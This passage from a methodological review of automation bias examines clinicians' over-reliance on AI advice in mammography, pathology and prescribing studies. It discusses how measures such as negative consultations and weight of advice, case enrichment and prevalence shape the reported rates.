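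Inexperienced readers rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill with BI-RADS at two. Of the system's 50 suggestions, 38 (76%) were correct. If readers gave these ratings at the end of the session, they had probably missed many of the errors. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high. It averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced one. Readers took less time per mammogram as the session went on, which could reflect practice with the program, growing reliance on it, or both.

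The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the radiologists without AI. The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers may therefore include both a gain from correct suggestions and a loss from wrong ones. If these readers would have been right half the time without AI (an invented figure), the correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 30. The two percentages also come from different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder or easier than the others.

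*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment that included the unaided reading Dratsch and colleagues left out. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery wall, in brain scans from 20 cases, with and without AI. Where the AI's finding was false, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI and seven of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers at each level, one or two unusually sceptical people could account for the last result, so it is weak evidence that long experience removes the bias.

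In mammography, too, the definitions of commission and omission errors depend on how the software displays its suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) describes a commission error as diagnosing cancer in a normal mammogram and an omission error as calling a mammogram with cancer normal. These definitions are based only on the reader's answer. But if a program explicitly labels a cancer benign and the radiologist agrees, the radiologist has acted on wrong advice, which is a commission error in the sense used for drug alerts. In that sense, an omission error requires software that marks some images and leaves others blank.

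### Cancers that a commercial system missed

Taib and colleagues studied software of that second kind, a commercial product from Lunit. Their ten readers worked in the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes, and six weeks later read the same 60 with it. The software marked every region it scored at 10 or more on a scale of suspicion from 0 to 100.

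The set contained 40 cancers, of which the software marked 26 correctly and missed 14, and 20 normal mammograms, of which it wrongly marked 14. On the cancers that the software missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from ten of the 14 cancers to five or six.

*The message matters*, a 2024 study, cites several earlier experiments that found similar results with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. People missed a cancer more often when the software failed to mark it than when they had no software.

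Readers unexpectedly raised fewer false alarms on normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked than they did on the same mammograms without AI. Median specificity on these 14 mammograms rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of them. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did with AI, although the software displayed three marks. Two of the marks had a score of 35% and the third had a score of 10%. Readers may well have found such low scores reassuring, in which case the scores influenced them more than the marks did.

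Both results reflect readers flagging cases less often in the second round. The same pattern would appear if readers had simply become less inclined to recall women, and the design cannot fully exclude this because everyone read without AI first. The eye-tracking results are weak evidence against this explanation. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' finding that visual search changed only when the AI's suggestions were false, whereas a general change of attitude might have affected all the cases. However, a reader can become less willing to recall women without looking at the images any differently.

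### Failing to look, or looking and deferring

A reader who misses a cancer that the software left unmarked may never have looked at that part of the breast, or may have looked straight at the cancer, felt some doubt, and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Both errors get the same score. Eye tracking can help to separate them by recording fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. If no fixation falls on the cancer, the search probably failed. If the reader fixates on the cancer for some time and still calls the image normal, the decision failed, and deference to the software becomes a plausible reason.

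The difference matters for prevention. Readers who stop searching might do better if the marks appeared only after they had examined the whole image. That would help less with readers who notice an unmarked cancer but then dismiss it. They may need to know how often the software misses cancers of that kind.

In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it on the cancers that the software missed. On the normal mammograms with wrong marks, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. Taib and colleagues interpret the first change as "reduced search effort" and the second as a more superficial review of the false marks. Both changes are statistically significant but very small. Over a reading of 25 seconds, the median time for mammograms without marks, the difference in fixation rate is less than one fixation. A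 change of that size seems unlikely to halve the number of cancers found by itself.

A rate per second also doesn't show where the reader looked. To tell whether a reader missed a cancer by not looking at it or by misjudging it, researchers have to outline the cancer and measure the fixations inside the outline. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports gaze by area. With AI support, radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent more of their fixation time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The study describes this as a more efficient search, which is fair when the software marks the right place. If the cancer is elsewhere, the same viewing pattern could lead a reader to miss it, and an experiment in which the software was always right would not show this.

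A fixation on the cancer does not prove that the reader recognised it. Similarly, in prescribing studies, people opened the right information and still made the error. Gaze data are more informative when combined with a record of the areas readers marked, their confidence, and the reasons they gave for changing an answer. Reasons are much easier to collect than eye movements, but people may not know why they changed their minds, and a radiologist may be reluctant to admit deferring to a machine.

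### Estimating tumour cells under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues chose a task with a numerical answer. Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation, which could misdirect the patient's treatment. Counting every cell would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and they often disagree.

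Twenty-eight of the 31 experts who completed the first round returned for the second. They were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician member of pathology staff. Fifteen had more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. The program also outlined the cells the AI had detected and displayed example images to explain the AI's reasoning.

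In each round, the experts judged ten of the patches with no time limit and the other ten under a ten-second countdown. The researchers made the two sets of patches comparable in difficulty and in the direction of the AI's errors, and randomised which set and which time condition came first.

The researchers measured automation bias by counting negative consultations, in which wrong advice turned a correct first judgement into a wrong one. They treated an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. Of the 560 judgements made with AI, 38 were negative consultations, or about 7%. Because this is a share of all judgements, it cannot be compared with the 60-point gap in accuracy among Dratsch and colleagues' readers. In 29 other cases, correct advice turned a wrong first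 judgement into a correct one.

| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Mean error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in negative consultations, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average reliance on the AI's estimate, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

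Overall, the experts made smaller errors with AI than without it. The countdown did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it made the errors in them larger. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on the AI, which was significantly higher under the countdown. They measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

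The evidence for greater reliance is stronger than the evidence for greater severity. All 28 experts contributed to the reliance comparison, and the researchers could test it formally. The severity comparison was between two groups of 19 estimates, and the researchers did not test it for significance because the data were too few and too uneven. The errors within each group also varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points. In a rough calculation that treats the 38 estimates as independent, the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so chance could easily have produced it. The researchers acknowledge that the identical counts of 19 are also weak evidence that time pressure leaves the frequency unchanged.

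The ten-second countdown may also have put only mild pressure on the pathologists, since they normally make this estimate with a brief look. In a laboratory, the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting. A pathologist there can hurry through several easy specimens to spend longer on a difficult one, which a separate countdown for each image doesn't allow.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Experts who had felt more confident about an image when they judged it alone also relied slightly less on the AI, while those who felt more confident during the reading with AI relied on it more. This last result does not establish that confidence causes reliance, since experts may feel more confident because their estimates already match the AI's.

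### What the image format leaves out

Reader studies preserve the image but remove much of its context. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study had no clinical background on the patient and could not look at other views of the slide. The researchers think this may have made some experts less diligent than they are in routine diagnosis. That could raise the rate of automation bias, since an expert who examines an image less carefully has less reason to reject a number already on the screen.

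In breast screening, the equivalent loss is the woman's earlier mammograms, which help a radiologist tell a new change from a harmless, long-standing feature. Readers in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* did not see them. Working without AI, they had markedly higher sensitivity and markedly lower specificity than the radiologists who made the original screening assessments. The set also contained far more cancer than is usual in screening, so the missing mammograms may explain only part of the difference. Whatever the cause, readers who are unusually quick to suspect cancer may treat an AI's marks differently from readers at work.

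Each participant in these experiments also works alone. Some screening programmes have two people read every mammogram as standard practice, so a second reader may notice a cancer that the first one missed. The sensitivity of 39% on cancers that the software missed therefore describes individual readers. However, two readers using the same software may both neglect the same unmarked area, and a study of single readers cannot measure how much a second reader would help.

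The experiments also tend to use a narrow range of cases and software. Dratsch and colleagues used only mammograms with standard BI-RADS ratings, and Taib and colleagues tested only one company's product; both papers list this as a limitation. Rosbach and colleagues recruited through an existing professional network, and they warn that the example images in their program may have increased trust in the AI. Their task also lacks the immediate danger of some clinical decisions, so they doubt that it captures the full stress of diagnostic work.

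Finally, participants in a reader study have little experience with the software. Taib and colleagues' readers knew mammography well but had limited experience of using AI with it. In an editorial accompanying their paper, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI system performing well might overlook a change after a software update. A radiologist who has used the same product for years may also have learned which kinds of cancer it tends to miss. Participants cannot learn this from ten correct suggestions at the start of a session.

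## Choosing the comparison and the measure

The experiments described so far report automation bias as 7% of judgements for the pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues, a 60-point gap in accuracy for inexperienced radiologists, and a 28.7-percentage-point increase in missed medicines for the e-prescribing students. These figures are hard to compare because each uses a different comparison or denominator, and the same behaviour can produce figures just as far apart. The pathologists were therefore not necessarily less biased than the radiologists or the students.

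### One data set, six answers

In an invented example, doctors judge 100 cases in which an AI system's advice is wrong, answering once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They get 80 cases right before the advice. Afterwards, they change 20 of those 80 answers to wrong ones and correct 2 of the other 20 because they took a second look. That leaves 62 right answers.

The 20 answers that changed from right to wrong are negative consultations. Suppose also that the doctors judge 300 cases with correct advice and get 92% of them right.

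| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate among initially right judgements | 20 of 80 | 25% |
| Negative consultations among cases with wrong advice | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Negative consultations among all cases | 20 of 400 | 5% |
| Net loss of accuracy from wrong advice | 80% − 62% | 18 points |
| Gap in accuracy between correct and wrong advice | 92% − 62% | 30 points |
| Relative increase in wrong decisions | from 20 to 38 | 90% |

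The switching rate measures how vulnerable doctors are to wrong advice when they already have the right answer. The net loss measures how many correct answers doctors lose to wrong advice across a group of cases, minus the two answers that improved.

The 5% depends heavily on how many cases with correct advice the researchers include. If they added 600 more, the figure would fall to 2%, even if the doctors behaved no differently. The relative increase depends on how accurate the doctors were before the advice. If 95 answers had been right at first and 77 afterwards, the net loss would still be 18 points, but wrong decisions would have risen from 5 to 23, an increase of 360%.

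Doctors can also show automation bias when the software improves their overall accuracy. If the doctors were right in 80% of the other 300 cases before they saw the correct advice, the software raised their accuracy across all 400 cases from 80% to 84.5%.

### What unaided judgements add

The 30-point gap in the example combines the help of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. With unaided accuracy of 80%, correct advice raises the doctors' accuracy by 12 points and wrong advice lowers it by 18. The same gap would be entirely help if their unaided accuracy were 62%, and entirely harm if it were 92%.

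These possibilities are indistinguishable in studies without unaided judgements, such as the mammography experiment and the trial with AI-trained physicians. An unaided comparison solves the problem if the cases are equally difficult in each condition. The safest way to ensure this is to use the same cases in every condition and randomise which version each participant sees, as in the e-prescribing experiment.

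Comparing aided participants with a separate unaided group measures the net loss in accuracy but not how many people changed their minds. If accuracy falls from 80% to 62%, the advice could have turned 20 of every 100 answers from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, or 38 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. In the second case, the advice had a much larger effect on individual decisions.

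### Two figures from a 2012 review

Later papers often cite two figures from the systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), contains her own version of the review and gives the counts behind both figures. The better known is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). It comes from pooling four studies, by Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003), Sowan (2006) and Southern (2009). The table shows how often clinicians made the error that matched the wrong advice.

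| Study | Task | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | Electrocardiograms | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai | Electrocardiograms | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Sowan | Drug infusion orders | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Southern | Electrocardiograms | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| All | | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

Clinicians without the software made the same errors 42% of the time. Anyone who counted only how often clinicians agreed with the wrong advice would have reported 54%, although most of those errors would probably have happened anyway. The difference is about 12 percentage points, or a 26% relative increase. In the invented example, the difference of 18 points is a 90% relative increase. The relative increase is much smaller here mainly because the clinicians in these studies made so many errors on their own.

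The 26% figure also rests on narrower evidence than its use in the AI literature suggests. Three of the four studies concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms, and all four date from 1995 to 2009. Sowan's study compared how well nurses found errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders, so the layout of the orders may have contributed to the difference. The pooled calculation counts judgements rather than people. Thirty physicians supplied all 360 judgements in Tsai's study, so the uncertainty may be greater than the interval suggests. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera for the 26%, but the figure comes from Goddard's calculation.

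The other figure, a range of 6% to 11% for negative consultations, comes from four different studies, by Friedman (1999, 6%), Westbrook (2005, 7%), Berner (2003, 8%) and McKibbon (2006, 11%). Most reported negative consultations only incidentally, and the denominator is all cases, including those in which the software helped. Friedman, for example, found that in 12% of cases the correct diagnosis was absent before consultation and present afterward, twice the rate of negative consultations.

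Westbrook's results show how much the choice of denominator can affect how often answers seem to go from right to wrong. Only 29% of the clinicians' answers were right before they used the system, and 50% were right afterwards. Seven percent of all answers went from right to wrong, which is about a quarter of the answers that were right at the start.

Rosbach and colleagues describe their 7% as consistent with the range from the review. Their denominator is also all judgements made with the software, so the percentage depends partly on how often the advice was wrong. Goddard notes that the studies in her review rarely reported this error rate. Similar percentages could come from clinicians who rarely followed frequent errors and from clinicians who often followed rare ones.

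### The same denominators in a real experiment

Goddard also ran an experiment and reported enough counts to compare several measures. Twenty-six British general practitioners (GPs) each prescribed for 20 written cases, saw advice from simulated software, and could then change their answers. The advice was correct in 364 of the 520 judgements and wrong in 156.

The GPs changed 27 answers from right to wrong, which is 5.2% of all judgements and 17.3% of the 156 made with wrong advice. Calculating the switching rate requires the number of right first answers among those 156, which the thesis's summary table does not report separately. If about half were right, as in the whole experiment, the rate was roughly 34%.

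The thesis describes the 17.3% as the share of incorrect advice that GPs followed. The figure leaves out GPs who replaced one wrong prescription with another that the software recommended, because following that advice did not lower their score. Of the 117 answers that GPs changed, 22 stayed right or stayed wrong, so some of these may belong in a count of advice followed.

The scoring may have created some of the negative consultations. Sometimes a GP first named the correct drug without giving a dose. If the GP then adopted a wrong dose from the software, Goddard counted the first answer as right. If the GP adopted the correct dose, she counted the same kind of answer as wrong. This makes the direction of each change clear but increases the number of changes in both directions. Three clinical experts scored 20 sample answers and agreed fairly well with each other and with her, but they could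 also see what each GP had written after the advice. A stricter method would have the scorers judge every first answer without seeing the second.

### Weight of advice

Negative consultations require answers that are either right or wrong. When clinicians estimate a number, such as a patient's risk of cancer, researchers can use the weight of advice. For a first estimate *I*, advice *A* and final estimate *F*,

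weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 30%, software puts it at 50%, and the doctor settles on 40%. The doctor has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor did not move, and 1 means the doctor adopted the advice completely.

Rosbach and colleagues describe where the formula fails. If the software had also estimated the risk at 30%, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined. In the original example, a final estimate of 55% gives a weight of 1.25 because the doctor went past the advice, and one of 26% gives −0.2 because the doctor moved away from it. Very small disagreements can produce extreme values, such as a weight of 3 when the advice is 31% and the final estimate is 33%. Researchers often replace weights below 0 with 0 and weights above 1 with 1, which can distort the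 average and hide unusual reactions.

The pathology experiment used a normalised version that always falls between 0 and 1:

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

This version ignores the direction of the change. The doctor who moved from 30% to 26% after advice of 50% scores 0.14, as if the advice had been slightly persuasive. The problem is greater when the first estimate comes from an earlier session, because estimates vary from day to day. Suppose a pathologist ignores the AI but estimates 35% or 25% at the second session instead of 30%. With advice of 50%, the original formula gives 0.25 and −0.25, which average to zero. The normalised formula gives 0.25 and 0.17, which wrongly indicates some reliance. The average of 0.51 that Rosbach and colleagues report, from sessions two weeks apart, probably includes some of this variation.

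They also used a regression to predict the expert's final estimate from the expert's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's estimate (weight 0.44). A regression preserves the direction of each change, but the AI's estimate can help to predict the final estimate without influencing it, because an expert and an AI that assess the same cells will tend to agree even if the expert ignores the AI.

A weight of advice does not by itself show that someone relied on the software too much. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the first estimate. People usually move only about 30% of the way, while GPs assessing cancer risk with AI in a 2022 study moved about 54%. The best weight also depends on accuracy. If the two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too high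 or too low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

*s*<sub>I</sub>² / (*s*<sub>I</sub>² + *s*<sub>A</sub>²),

where *s*<sub>I</sub> and *s*<sub>A</sub> are the typical sizes of the doctor's and the software's errors. Equal errors give 0.5. If the doctor is typically off by 20 points and the software by 10, the best weight is 0.8, and a doctor who moves halfway relies on the software too little.

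### Whether to ask for a first judgement

Goddard calls negative consultations, in which a person changes a correct answer to a wrong one after advice, the clearest measure of automation bias, because a count of wrong decisions after wrong advice includes people who already had the same wrong answer. Both this measure and the weight of advice require participants to make a judgement before they see the advice, which changes the task. Many clinical tools show a risk score or mark an image as soon as the clinician opens the case, so the clinician may never form an independent opinion.

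If an experiment requires every participant to reach a diagnosis before seeing the advice, participants do some of the checking that automation bias would have led them to skip. They may also defend an answer once they have committed to it. Both effects would make wrong advice look less harmful than it is in practice. But participants who know that advice is coming may give a careless first answer and abandon it easily, which would inflate the switching rate.

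The difficulty is smaller when clinicians normally decide before the software responds. If a drug alert appears after a doctor enters a prescription, the prescription already records the first decision, so researchers don't need to ask for it. For other tools, researchers can collect the first judgement in an earlier session, as Rosbach and colleagues did. This keeps the task with AI closer to normal use but adds the effects of memory and day-to-day variation. Researchers can instead use a separate unaided group, which avoids both problems but does not show which individuals changed their minds.

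Research on other influences on diagnosis has a similar problem. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, criticise an experiment in which patients suggested a diagnosis to their doctors, because nobody had recorded what the doctors suspected beforehand. The suggestion might have shifted an existing judgement or introduced a new hypothesis that the doctors then tried to confirm. Martínez and Martínez recommend having some participants form a diagnosis before the suggestion and others afterwards.

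Researchers could adapt this design to AI advice by randomising participants to three groups. One group would work without advice, another would see it immediately, and the third would give an answer before seeing it. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that on cases with wrong advice, 80% of answers are right in the unaided group, 62% in the group that answers first and 50% in the group that sees the advice immediately. Asking for a first answer would then have hidden 12 of the 30 percentage points of harm. The third group would still be useful for studying how people change their minds. However, the design needs more participants, and clinicians are hard to recruit.

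### Other explanations for following wrong advice

Anchoring is the disproportionate influence of an initial piece of information on a later judgement, even if the information is arbitrary. Martínez and Martínez give the example of telling a doctor that someone is the 47th patient of the day. Rosbach and colleagues regard anchoring on an AI's output as one facet of automation bias. But the two have different implications, because a doctor might be drawn towards any number on the screen, whatever its source. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a number as an AI estimate and others the same number as an irrelevant case label. If both groups' estimates moved equally far towards the number, trust in automation would not be needed to explain the effect.

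Wrong advice can also lead to confirmation bias in the search for evidence. A doctor who reads that an AI suspects pneumonia may order only tests that could support that diagnosis. This doctor would look diligent if researchers only counted tests ordered or pages opened. Martínez and Martínez recommend examining which information participants request, especially whether it could rule out the suggested diagnosis.

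Reasonable trust is harder to separate from automation bias, because a sensible strategy can produce many negative consultations. In Goddard's experiment, the GPs were right 50.4% of the time before they saw any advice and 58.3% of the time afterwards, while the software was right 70% of the time. A GP who knew the software was more accurate but could not tell good advice from bad would have done best to accept all of it, for an expected score of 70%. If every GP had done this, every right first answer in the cases with wrong advice would have become a negative consultation, giving roughly 79 instead of 27, again assuming that half of those first answers were right.

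The GPs seem to have had trouble telling good advice from bad. Of the 95 changes that turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, 28% were for the worse, close to the 30% of advice that was wrong. That is about the share we would expect if GPs who decided to change an answer took whatever the software offered. In the invented example, by contrast, the software is right in 75% of cases and the doctors are right in 80% without it, so accepting all its advice would make them less accurate. Whether following advice is reasonable also depends on how much effort it takes to check and how serious an error would be, so an experimenter needs to record whether participants could have found the error with the information and time available.

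Lack of knowledge can look like automation bias in any study that counts only final answers. Recording participants' answers before the advice removes most of these cases. Suppose 100 participants know nothing about a question with two possible answers. About 50 will guess correctly, and if all of them then accept wrong advice, the researchers will record 50 negative consultations by people who never knew the answer. Asking participants how confident they are helps to identify such guesses. On Goddard's six-point scale, GPs' average confidence before the advice was 3.76 for answers they later changed and 4.5 for answers they kept.

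A count of negative consultations can also underestimate the harm done by the advice. In the invented data set, it ignores the 18 answers that were wrong both before and after the advice. Some of the doctors who gave them might have corrected themselves with another minute's thought if the software had not agreed with them. Finding out how many requires an unaided group that also has a chance to revise its answers.

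### Reported trust and actual acceptance

Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for any of these measures, though they are easier to collect. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, ten with a correct AI recommendation and 11 with a deliberately wrong one. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and, on the same screen, rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers told them only afterwards whether the recommendation was correct, and averaged the three ratings into a trust score.

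Participants gave wrong recommendations trust scores 0.77 points lower than correct ones, after adjustment for other differences between cases and participants. Judging by trust scores alone, they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). In one group of 34, the average trust score fell from 5.38 on the previous case to 3.56 on the first wrong recommendation, but 16 of the 34 still accepted it.

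These results do not show that individual participants accepted advice they distrusted. Suppose everyone who accepted a recommendation gave it a trust score of 5 and everyone who rejected one gave it a 3. Participants accepted about 84% of correct recommendations, so with these invented scores the averages would be 4.0 for wrong recommendations and 4.7 for correct ones. That difference is close to the one in the study, even though every participant's trust would match their decision. Choudhury and colleagues did not analyse whether individuals' trust scores led to their decisions. Reporting trust scores separately for accepted and rejected recommendations would help settle the question.

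The 50% acceptance rate does not measure automation bias either, because participants gave no diagnosis of their own before seeing the recommendation. Some may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the error, and the study did not set out to test their diagnostic skill. Missing answers had a smaller effect. Half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case. They failed to record a decision 50 times, and the researchers counted these as rejections. Excluding them raises the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations to 51.7% and lowers the rejection rate for correct ones from 16.5% to 13.1%.

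Goddard's results also suggest that general questions about trust predict little. GPs who said they trusted clinical decision support in general changed their answers about as often as the others. Those who said after the experiment that they trusted this software had changed more answers, but they may have given that rating because they found the advice persuasive. They also switched more often from a correct answer to an incorrect one, though with only 26 GPs the difference was not statistically significant.

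Even recording whether clinicians accept or reject advice can be too crude. Choudhury and colleagues cite research in which intensive care clinicians accepted parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected others, or delayed acting on it. When advice has several parts, such as a drug, a dose and a start time, researchers can record each part separately and count how many wrong parts reach the final order.

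## Choosing the cases and how often the AI is wrong

Every measure of automation bias depends on judgements where the AI's advice was wrong, and these are uncommon in clinical practice. The disease may also be rare. Researchers therefore use enriched sets of cases, which have a higher proportion of disease, AI errors, or both than practice does. This makes experiments feasible, but it also changes what participants expect to find and how much they trust the software.

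### Why researchers enrich the cases

Researchers would collect cancers that the AI missed very slowly if they used consecutive breast screening cases. *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013) gives the incidence of breast cancer as about seven per 1,000 women. If an AI system missed 10% of cancers (an invented figure), researchers would need about 20,000 consecutive mammograms to obtain the 14 missed cancers that Taib and colleagues used.

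Soh and colleagues assembled a set of 200 mammograms for each of ten expert readers from that reader's own past reports. They aimed for ten cancers the reader had found, ten the reader had missed, 20 false alarms and 160 normal cases. One case in ten was therefore a cancer, about 14 times the rate in screening. Five years of records did not contain enough missed cancers for five of the readers.

Adding more cases with disease to an experiment makes the software's marks more likely to be correct. Suppose a program marks 90% of cancers and wrongly marks 10% of normal mammograms (invented rates). Among 1,000 women in a clinic, seven of whom have cancer, it would mark about six cancers and 99 normal mammograms, so only 6% of the marked mammograms would contain cancer. In an experimental set that is half cancer, 90% of them would. With the same program and settings, a reader who agreed with every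 mark would usually be right about the marked mammograms in the experiment but nearly always wrong about those in the clinic.

Readers may also expect the set of cases to be unusual. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers who were free to recall as many women as they liked recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of cases, whereas about 10% is usual at a first screening in Australia. They may have expected extra cancers, but they also knew that no patient would be affected, and they had no clinical histories or earlier mammograms. The experiment cannot show how much each of these factors contributed to the high recall rates.

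### How many wrong outputs an experiment needs

Suppose researchers expect clinicians to follow 20% of wrong outputs and want to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. If every judgement were independent, the number of wrong-advice judgements they need would be

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the expected rate and *d* is the margin. With *p* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, this gives about 61.

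Judgements by the same clinician are not independent, however. A doctor who follows one wrong output is more likely than a colleague to follow the next, so five judgements from one doctor carry less information than one judgement from each of five doctors. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this similarity as the share of all the variation that lies between clinicians. The design effect is the factor by which it increases the number of judgements needed. For *m* wrong outputs per clinician,

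design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If each clinician sees five wrong outputs, and we assume a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same clinician, the design effect is 1.4. This raises the number of judgements needed from 61 to about 86, which seventeen or eighteen clinicians could supply. The number of cases each clinician must review depends on how often the AI is wrong.

| | AI wrong in 30% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
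|---|---|---|
| Wrong-advice judgements needed | 86 | 86 |
| Judgements in total | about 290 | about 4,300 |
| Cases for each clinician | about 17 | 250 |

If each case took two minutes, a figure invented for illustration, each clinician would work for about 35 minutes in the first experiment and more than eight hours in the second. Few researchers can pay for that much clinician time, which is the practical reason for planting so many errors.

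Giving each clinician more wrong outputs reduces the number of clinicians needed, but it also raises the design effect and therefore the total number of judgements. With 20 wrong outputs each, the design effect rises to 2.9, and the experiment needs about 178 wrong-advice judgements from nine clinicians.

This calculation treats the clinicians as a sample but not the wrong outputs, which is the double standard Hammond described. The choice of outputs matters because some errors fool nearly everyone and others hardly anyone. If all the clinicians see the same five wrong outputs, and 10% of the variation lies between cases (again an assumption), the margin cannot fall below about 11 points, however many clinicians take part. A cheap remedy is to prepare a larger pool of errors and give different clinicians different ones.

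Experiments that rely on a real system's mistakes can easily have too few of them to measure automation bias. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 reader study, collected 1,300 assessments of ear images. Its published counts imply that clinicians whose first diagnosis was right received a wrong recommendation fewer than 50 times, and changed to a wrong diagnosis in 13 of those cases. Another 33 correct diagnoses became wrong even though the AI had agreed with them, so wrong advice cannot explain those changes. Clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's output, which makes the study strong evidence that the system helped but much less informative about automation bias.

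### Carrying the result over to practice

Researchers may be tempted to scale down a rate from an enriched experiment to reflect the AI's lower error rate in practice. The following rates are invented.

| Setting | Wrong outputs per 1,000 cases | Share followed | Wrong decisions per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, AI wrong in 30% of cases | 300 | 40% | 120 |
| Practice, AI wrong in 2%, same behaviour | 20 | 40% | 8 |
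| Practice, AI wrong in 2%, less watchful clinicians | 20 | 70% | 14 |

Scaling 120 by the ratio of the two error rates gives 8. This is right only if clinicians follow the same share of wrong outputs in both settings. If the rarity of errors makes them less watchful and they follow 70%, the number is 14. If the experiment made clinicians more compliant than they are at work, where they would follow only 20%, the number is 4. An estimate for practice therefore needs evidence on how the share changes when disease and errors become rare.

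### When disease is rare

The prevalence effect is the change in how often people detect a target when it becomes rarer or more common. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, describe a well-known laboratory example in which people searched cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and up to 30% when 1% of the images did.

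The two main explanations, which may both be true, are that people who rarely find a target become less willing to call a doubtful object a target, and that they stop searching sooner. Eye-movement studies support the second, since in most misses at low prevalence the eyes had not landed on the target.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case was read by one radiologist. Later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at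 work were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. False alarms were less common at work (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), but chance could explain the difference.

The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so the two conditions differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced misses at work. They also explain that changing prevalence alone would be difficult, because radiologists would notice a clinic suddenly full of cancers, and a laboratory session at 1% would need thousands of normal mammograms. The combined difference is arguably the useful one for judging an enriched laboratory study, since such a study has both high prevalence and readers who know they are in a study.

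Kunar and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues in which changing how common chest abnormalities were made little difference to the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That area measures how well readers separate diseased from healthy cases, whatever threshold they use for calling a case abnormal. Readers could therefore miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms without changing their score. A 2008 reanalysis of the same data found changes in readers' confidence ratings, which would fit a shift in threshold.

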